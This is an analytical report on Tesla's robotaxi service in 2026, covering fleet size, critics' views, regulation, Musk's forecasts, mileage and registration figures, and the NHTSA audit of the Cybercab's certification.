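This would be a problem for Tesla even if the cars drove better than people, because the public would see a crash report almost every day. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Electrek's claim that the cars crashed four times as often as human drivers, which rests on a poor comparison. But Musk did cite software readiness on the call, in his answer about version 15, though Electrek said he hadn't.

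### Other critics

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticised Tesla's claims about its California service, thinks the stuck cars are a sign that the technology is not ready. He told Bloomberg, in the article Insurance Journal reprinted, that Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". He saw the Texas service as mostly a showcase for the public and investors.

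The timing of the Dallas and Houston launches gives this some support. Tesla opened there four days before the earnings call, and Axios' transport correspondent, Joann Muller, thought it wanted progress to show investors. She called the rollout "pretty conservative" and noted that Houston started with just two cars. But Tesla was also planning depots and car washes in several cities, which suggests it wanted more than publicity.

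Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, said the fleet was "well short of even our very bearish outlook", but he was more sympathetic about the causes. He called driverless ride-hailing an extremely difficult technical challenge and thought Tesla was being cautious because mistakes have such serious consequences. The usual example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. One of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in California in 2023. State and federal investigations followed, Cruise lost its operating permit, and GM eventually closed the robotaxi business.

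Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law who specialises in autonomous technologies, predicted that Tesla would rely on "crutches" for some time. The article doesn't list them, but safety monitors, remote operators and restricted routes would all fit. He said he wanted Waymo to have competition, but that Tesla hadn't yet shown it could provide any.

Nelson and Smith can both be right, since a company whose software is not yet reliable enough ought to be cautious. They disagree mainly about whether Tesla deserves credit for the caution.

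### Regulators

Musk has often blamed regulators for the slow rollout. In October 2024 he said California had "quite a long regulatory approval process". In January 2026 he told investors that a federal law overriding state rules would be a big factor in how fast Tesla could expand, according to VectorShift's transcript. In July, Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said rules differed from city to city, CTV News reported.

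None of this explains the small fleet in Texas, where cities can't regulate automated vehicles and state rules are light. Under the same rules, Waymo had nearly 14 times as many vehicles registered there as Tesla.

Tesla also obtained test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but had not opened a service in either state by June 2026. This is weaker evidence, because a test permit does not necessarily allow a company to sell rides, and Tesla may have been using the permits for testing.

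California's rules are much stricter, but Tesla had hardly tried to meet them. Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026) reported in February that Tesla held only the entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles with the state since 2019, and only 562 since 2016. Waymo logged more than 13 million miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023.

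California's proposed rules would require a company to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it could apply to test without one. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would reach that total in 50 days. Tesla objected to the minimum mileage, to having to test on California roads and to "overly burdensome" reporting of crashes and system failures. This is a guess, but the reporting may have bothered Tesla more than the driving, given how long it kept its crash narratives secret.

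Smith said Tesla implied that "they are ready and regulators are not", when the reverse was true. He has advised California's Department of Motor Vehicles, so he is not a neutral judge of its rules, but Tesla's test record supports his claim.

### Vehicles

Tesla had plenty of cars for a larger fleet. Its robotaxis were Model Ys, and its Berlin factory alone built more than 61,000 vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,000 every day and a half. On the April call Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said that battery packs were limiting production. That limit matters for the hundreds of thousands of cars Tesla sells each quarter, but a few dozen robotaxis need too few packs to be affected by it.

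Tesla may even have had spare robotaxis. In mid-May, Robotaxi Tracker listed 56 Austin cars as inactive, and the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported in June that Tesla had withdrawn 158 cars from the Bay Area. But retired or unreported cars could account for both figures, so they don't show that Tesla had working cars ready for passengers.

### Cleaning, charging and staff

A robotaxi company also needs places to clean, charge and repair its cars. Bloomberg found plans for several in spring 2026:

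- **Austin:** an expanded service centre with charging stations and a "robocar" car wash, at a cost of more than $2 million
- **Irving, near Dallas:** a 35,000-square-foot centre where the cars would be charged, cleaned and checked every day
- **Las Vegas:** a car wash for Cybercabs
- **Chandler and Mesa, near Phoenix:** at least two charging stations for the company's own use

Until then, Tesla relied on its existing charging stations and service centres, according to a statement Bloomberg attributed to Musk on the April call. Alvarez's transcript of that call doesn't include the statement, but Moravy and Taneja made much the same point in January. Moravy also argued that the network made Tesla the only company able to grow as fast as the market would need.

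The existing sites should have been enough for the fleet of May 2026. If each car needed half an hour at a fast charger and 15 minutes of cleaning a day, the 42 registered cars would need 21 hours of charging and 10.5 hours of cleaning. A few chargers could provide that charging overnight. A thousand cars would need 500 hours of charging and 250 hours of cleaning a day, enough to justify dedicated depots.

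Elluswamy said in January that running more monitored cars had exposed problems with charging, so operational problems may have caused some delays. In July Taneja spoke of "different kinks" in operations as well as software, which Tesla wanted to solve with a smaller fleet first.

On its July call, Tesla's management also played down the number of cars, arguing that robotaxis run nearly around the clock and that miles are a better measure. But total driverless mileage rose by only about 130,000 miles in the three weeks before the call. With about 60 cars, that is roughly 100 miles per car per day, or seven hours of driving at 15 mph. Even allowing for some empty trips, the cars must have stood still for much of the day.

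Remote staffing is harder to separate from the software, because the number of operators needed depends on how often cars need help. If each car needs ten minutes of help an hour, one operator can look after at most six cars, and a fleet of 1,000 needs about 170 operators on duty. If each car needs ten minutes a day, seven operators on duty could handle the same fleet, though some cars would have to wait at busy times. Zhou Guang, head of the Chinese self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, told National Business Daily that good operations matter but ultimately depend on the driving model continuing to improve.

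### Telling caution from inability

A cautious company with capable software would run few cars in small zones and avoid difficult roads, but so would a company whose software can't yet cope. Other observations make it easier to tell the two apart from outside.

| Observation | Capable software, cautious company | Software not yet capable | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for remote help | Rare | Frequent | Tesla gave no figures |
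| Interventions by safety monitors | Rare | Frequent | Tesla gave no figures |
| Known faults | Rarely return | Return | A second car hit a chain in May |
| Limits on hours, area and roads | Tesla lifts them steadily | They stay in place | Evening hours and all of Austin opened, but not highways |
| Tesla's own targets | Modest, and mostly met | Missed | Missed |

The figures in the first two rows would be the most informative. Tesla has them but hasn't published them, which is only weak evidence of bad results because its competitors also kept their figures for remote help secret. The second chain collision counts against the software, but it was one minor crash. The lifting of limits in May and June and the fleet's growth from September count in the software's favor, although Tesla had newer software by September.

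The missed targets are the best evidence that Tesla had not planned to go this slowly. In October 2025, Musk expected 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of that year. If Tesla had chosen a slow rollout from the start, he would have had no reason to forecast a fleet ten times the size of the one it had the following spring. Tesla had probably become cautious by May because the software needed more work than Musk had expected.

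## Musk's forecast for the end of 2026 and what followed

In May 2026 Elon Musk forecast that cars with no safety monitor would be widespread in the United States by the end of the year. The number of driverless vehicles Tesla listed in Texas grew more than fortyfold over the next six months, but in early December the company still offered driverless rides in only two states, Texas and Florida. Nothing Tesla had announced for the rest of the month would make them much more widespread.

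### The speech in Tel Aviv

On 18 May Musk spoke by video link to the Smart Mobility Summit, organised by Israel's transport ministry. He said that Tesla already had cars driving in Texas without monitors and that such cars would spread.

Accounts of the speech differ on how widely Musk expected cars without human monitors to spread. Reuters' *Tesla's Musk expects widespread use in US of cars without human monitors* reported that he expected them to become "more widespread" later in the year and to expand nationwide. *Elon Musk* (2026), from the Israeli business news site CTech, reported that he thought it likely they would be "widely available" in the US by year-end and that he hoped Israel would get them too. Neither account quotes his words on this point, so the "likely" may be his or the reporter's. The "probably" in the Reuters report applies to a different forecast, about the share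 of driving that AI will do.

Tesla had a few dozen driverless cars in three cities at the time, so adding a handful in a fourth would have made them "more widespread", but "widely available" suggests that a large share of Americans could book one. Musk didn't define the term by cars, cities or states in any of the accounts, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

Musk was more specific about the longer term, saying that in five years, "and certainly 10 years", AI would probably drive 90% of all distance travelled, and that driving one's own car would become "quite a niche thing". Globes' *Elon Musk* (2026) reported the forecast as 90% of all vehicles in ten years, which would be much harder to achieve.

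### Earlier forecasts

Musk's earlier forecasts about robotaxis had numbers attached, and he missed all three of the ones below by a wide margin.

| When he made it | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019, at a Tesla investor event | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None; the service opened in June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars |
| July 2025, on an earnings call | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Rides in Austin and the Bay Area, all with an employee on board |
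| October 2025 | 500 or more cars in the Austin area | End of 2025 | Volunteers had found 32 by December |

The second forecast depended on regulators' approval. But Austin and the Bay Area together have less than 3% of the US population, and regulators weren't the reason every Austin car still had a monitor.

Tesla eventually reached its target of 500 cars in Austin, probably about ten or eleven months late. By the end of October 2026 it had registered 573 Cybercabs in Texas, and Austin was then the only city where the public could ride in one. The date Tesla reached the target is uncertain because some of those cars may have been parked.

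A million robotaxis in operation is still a target, and Kothari notes that it is one of the goals in the $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025. Musk therefore has a personal stake in how investors see the service's prospects, as well as a long record of optimism about it.

### From July to early December

Tesla's growth was slow over the summer and fast from September:

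- 22 July: Tesla put its driverless total at 380,000 miles.
- 20 August: Bonk reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors.
- 3 September: Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin. On the same day it announced a million driverless miles, a total that Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, called a sharp increase on six weeks earlier.
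- 26 October: Tesla extended its Houston zone from the northwestern suburbs to downtown and Bellaire.
- 11 November: The Model Ys in Dallas began to run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat.
- 13 November: Tesla opened orders for the Cybercab.
- 19 November: Cybercab rides reached Dallas, as Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had promised investors in October.
- 2 December: Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, and it was adding the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park to its Austin zone.

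*单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the Dallas change but doesn't explain what happened at night before then. The cars may not have run, or they may have carried an employee, which would be hard to reconcile with Tesla's description of the Dallas service as unsupervised from the start.

Mileage is probably the best measure of the growth, because parked cars don't add to it. The figures below come from Tesla's own totals, and the last is from its weekly safety report.

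| Period | Driverless miles per day |
|---|---|
| 1–22 July | About 6,000 |
| 22 July to 3 September | About 14,000 |
| Rest of September | About 37,000 |
| Week to 18 October | About 80,000 |

That is a thirteenfold increase in three months. If each car drove 100 miles a day, 80,000 miles would take 800 cars.

Tesla announced 10 million miles on 2 December but, Kothari reported, didn't specify whether the figure covers supervised driving or tests before paid rides began. The driverless total was probably a little over 3 million by 18 October, so reaching 10 million with driverless cars alone would have taken an average of more than a million miles a week after that, nearly twice the October record. Mileage would have had to grow by about 17% a week. If the figure also includes the roughly 2 million miles that cars with a monitor or driver had covered by June, growth of about 7% a week would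 have been enough. Either is possible, since 苏 reported in October that the mileage was growing by double-digit percentages every week. Most of the 10 million miles were therefore probably driverless.

### Registered cars and cars that riders saw

The Texas register of automated vehicles shows the same acceleration.

| Date | Cybercabs | Model Ys | All Teslas | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | – | – | 42 | 577 |
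| 1 September | 45 | About 269 | About 314 | – |
| Just before the 17 November batch | 573 | 733 | 1,306 | 1,321 |
| After the 17 November batch | 773 | 734 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| 26 November | 1,107 | – | About 1,840, if the Model Ys hadn't changed | – |

The September row comes from 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), a Chinese car news item which reported that the Cybercab had just appeared on Tesla's list for the first time. The 17 November figures are from IT之家.

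Tesla first passed Waymo in registered vehicles on 10 November. Waymo briefly retook the lead, and then Tesla added 201 vehicles in one batch on the afternoon of 17 November. On Thanksgiving, 26 November, Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs, its largest number in one day, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). These are only registration dates, and a registered car may not yet be in service.

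Hale also gave the total of 1,107 Cybercabs, and contrasted it with the 518 that volunteer riders had logged. Most of the gap comes from timing, so it is not good evidence that half the cars were idle. Tesla had registered 534 of the 1,107 cars since 17 November, less than two weeks before Hale's article, and volunteers had had little chance to see them. The 518 logged cars are 90% of the 573 registered before that date. In May the volunteers' cumulative count was 93% of the official one, so their coverage of the older cars had hardly changed. The newer cars may or may not have been in service.

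Robotaxi Tracker's total of more than 1,300 cars in early December covers all of Tesla's areas, so it may include Bay Area cars with a driver. The site's totals also often include cars that are no longer in use. The number of driverless Teslas carrying passengers in early December was therefore probably between several hundred and about 1,500.

### Cities with driverless rides

On 19 November Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, listed eight cities with Tesla's service, besides the Bay Area.

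| State | Cities | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Austin, Dallas | Model Y and Cybercab |
| Texas | Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio | Model Y |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Model Y, with the Cybercab due in Miami on 10 December |
| California | San Francisco Bay Area | Model Y with a driver |

Kothari names the Bay Area as the place where people supervise the cars, which implies that the other eight cities have driverless rides. The evidence for driverless rides is strongest in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Robotaxi Tracker had listed driverless Teslas in Florida by early September, but some cars in the newer cities may still have had a human monitor.

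The service was also heavily concentrated in Austin, which accounted for 438,000 of Tesla's 558,000 driverless miles (78%) in the week to 18 October. At 100 miles per car per day, the remaining 120,000 miles would require about 170 cars across all the other cities.

Houston had 34 driverless Model Ys on the day Tesla enlarged its zone there, according to a Robotaxi Tracker count cited in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). The new zone was shaped like a rocket, with the original 25 square miles as its nose, and Tesla announced it with the words "Houston, we have liftoff."

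Tesla did not serve all of the rocket-shaped zone on its Houston map. Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker, went to Houston to try the service. *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) describes his video, in which he places a pickup pin downtown, well inside the published zone, and the app refuses it. McKanna said that robotaxi companies' maps were often "kind of fake", because the cars do not go everywhere inside the boundary, but that Houston's was the worst he had seen. The Reuters reporter had met the same problem at Dallas City Hall in the spring. A list of cities, or even the area of a zone, can therefore overstate where people could ride.

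### Waiting times since June

Nobody seems to have published measurements of Tesla's waiting times after June 2026 comparable to Reuters' three weeks of checks in April. Tesla blocked Robotaxi Tracker's automatic checks in May, and later accounts mostly describe single rides.

Those accounts were often about slow trips, not slow pickups. According to Lambert, the app sold one rider a 2.3-mile trip in August that would take 66 minutes, which is slower than walking. The Cybercab's 70-minute detour around Austin's highways followed in September. McKanna's app in Houston quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block ride. These cases show that Tesla's routing faults from the spring persisted after the shortage of cars ended. They don't show what a typical customer experienced, since people rarely post about a normal taxi ride.

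The square root law gives a rough estimate of how much the larger fleet should have shortened waits. In Austin, ten times as many idle cars in the same zone would cut a car's drive to the rider from 15 minutes to about 5. The actual improvement depends on demand, which nobody outside Tesla knows.

Houston is less promising. The tracker had verified six driverless cars there in May and 34 by late October, a nearly sixfold increase. Assuming the same share were idle, the average drive to a rider got shorter only if the new zone is smaller than about 140 square miles. Tesla tends to enlarge a zone as soon as it has more cars, which can easily cancel any reduction in driving distance.

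### Tesla and Waymo in Austin

In late October, a chart on X showed Tesla ahead of Waymo in Austin, with 438,000 driverless miles in a week to Waymo's 406,000. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest."

Both numbers were genuine, but they covered different periods. Tesla's was for the week to 18 October, its best so far. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Waymo's was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Waymo would have needed to grow by only 8% since the spring to match Tesla's figure. Its registered fleet in Texas more than doubled between late May and mid-November, so Waymo may well have been ahead in Austin that week, although the register doesn't show how many of those cars were there.

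Waymo drove 3.9 million driverless miles a week nationwide in the spring, seven times Tesla's total in its best week. It drove more in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network. Judging from Tesla's 10-million-mile announcement, the national ratio had probably fallen from seven to about four or five by the end of November, but that estimate again uses Waymo's mileage from the spring and Tesla's from the autumn.

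Even so, this was a big change from May, when Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin and Waymo had more than 250. Five months later, the two companies' mileage there was at least comparable.

### Selling the Cybercab

Until late 2026, every Cybercab went into Tesla's own fleet. On the October earnings call, Lars Moravy, the head of vehicle engineering, said Tesla wanted to deliver a small number to customers by the end of the year. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* describes these deliveries as a pilot to study ownership and fleet management once the cars leave Tesla's control.

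Cybercab orders opened on 13 November, by invitation only. *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the price was $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, and that Musk himself thought the monthly fee was too high. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that buyers had to pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and that the purchase price included the first month's fee. Over five years the subscription would add about $17,600, for a total of roughly $47,600.

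Private sales matter to the forecast because Musk spoke in Tel Aviv of driverless cars in general, not just taxis. If thousands of people owned driverless cars, the technology could become widespread without Tesla opening Robotaxi in any new city. But Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk promised only "a few" sales that month and larger numbers during 2027. One reason was that owners still could not free a stuck car themselves.

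### The federal inquiry into the Cybercab

NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ26002) on the day of the Cybercab's first paid rides to examine how Tesla decided that the car was legal. The query is not a finding that the car is unsafe.

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No agency approves a model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can check the certification afterwards. NHTSA wrote many of those standards for cars with a driver. The brake standard, for example, has long called for a foot control, and another standard deals with mirrors. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

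A company with such a car can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but the law has long limited each maker to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. Tesla instead told the agency that the Cybercab complied with all "applicable" standards. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the inquiry, NHTSA says it will consider how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply.

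Tesla's position has some logic, because a rule about how a brake pedal should work means little in a car without one. But if a maker could avoid any standard by leaving out the part it regulates, the exemption procedure would have little purpose. The better test is whether the car provides the same protection in another way, for instance whether its software brakes at least as reliably as a driver using a pedal. NHTSA has asked for the technical data on this.

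NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests. Tesla wanted more time to answer, but the agency gave it only 30 extra days, until 30 October, according to 苏. The inquiry had not stopped the rollout by early December. After the October deadline, Tesla took orders for the Cybercab, brought it to Dallas and registered more than 500 additional Cybercabs in Texas.

NHTSA estimated in September that the inquiry covered 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla had started with only a small number in service. By 26 November, Cybercabs made up about 60% of the vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas. If NHTSA rejected the certification, Tesla might have to recall the cars or seek an exemption. A software update, which Tesla often uses in recalls, would not fix the problem. An exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles, which would cover the fleet of November 2026 but not the mass production Tesla is planning. The agency could also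 change the standards, so an outright ban on the Cybercab seems unlikely.

### Were driverless Teslas widespread?

The table compares late May with early December by several possible meanings of the word.

| Meaning of "widespread" | Late May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States with driverless rides | 1 | 2 |
| Cities | 3 | 8 |
| Metropolitan areas | 3 | 7, since Dallas and Fort Worth share one |
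| Share of Americans living in those areas | 5.5% | 10% |
| Tesla vehicles on the Texas register | 42 | About 1,840 |

The population shares are based on the US Census Bureau's estimates for 2024 and count everyone in each metropolitan area. They are upper limits because Tesla's zones cover only part of each area. If a third of residents lived inside a zone, about 3% of Americans could have booked a driverless Tesla near their home.

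Musk's forecast came true before the end of the summer if it meant only that the service would be "more widespread", the wording in Reuters' report. It was wrong on any of the stronger readings, such as nationwide or widely available, because the service was in only two of the 50 states and at least nine in ten Americans could not use it at home. His July 2025 forecast suggests the scale he had in mind. He aimed then to reach half the US population, five times the most generous estimate for December 2026.

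Tesla could not close that gap in the last weeks of the year. The Cybercab's arrival in Miami on 10 December would add a new vehicle to a city that already had the service. Tesla named Las Vegas and Arizona as its next markets. If Las Vegas and Phoenix both opened before 31 December, the service would reach four states and about 12% of the population.

The forecast was still much closer to the truth than Musk's earlier ones. In 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis for a year in which Tesla had none. In May 2026 he predicted rapid growth, and the service did grow rapidly, though mostly in one city. Extrapolating from the spring, when the service added a few cars a month, would have given a worse estimate of the fleet's size than Musk's forecast but a better estimate of the number of states.

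### The forecast for 2031 to 2036

The 90% forecast can't be judged yet, but it would require very fast growth. Waymo's weekly average in the spring and Tesla's best week in October add up to about 4.5 million driverless miles. Over a year that is about 230 million miles, or 0.007% of the 3.2 trillion that Americans drive. To reach 90%, driverless mileage would have to multiply by 2.6 every year for ten years, or by 6.6 every year for five. Tesla grew faster than that in 2026, but it started from almost nothing.

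The two versions of the forecast also differ in what they would require. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new car from now on drove itself, ten years of sales would equal only about 55% of the present fleet. Reaching 90% of all vehicles, as in Globes' version, would require converting tens of millions of old cars or scrapping them early.

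Ninety per cent of the distance is an easier target, because a robotaxi can drive far more than a private car. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, about 58 million robotaxis could cover it, which is less than four years of American car sales. Tesla's installed capacity for the Cybercab was just over 125,000 a year in autumn 2026. It planned a new Berlin plant that could make up to a million a year, starting production in 2029. Even that plant would need decades to build such a fleet alone. The five-year version of the forecast therefore looks unachievable, and the ten-year version would need most of the car industry to switch to driverless vehicles by the early 2030s.
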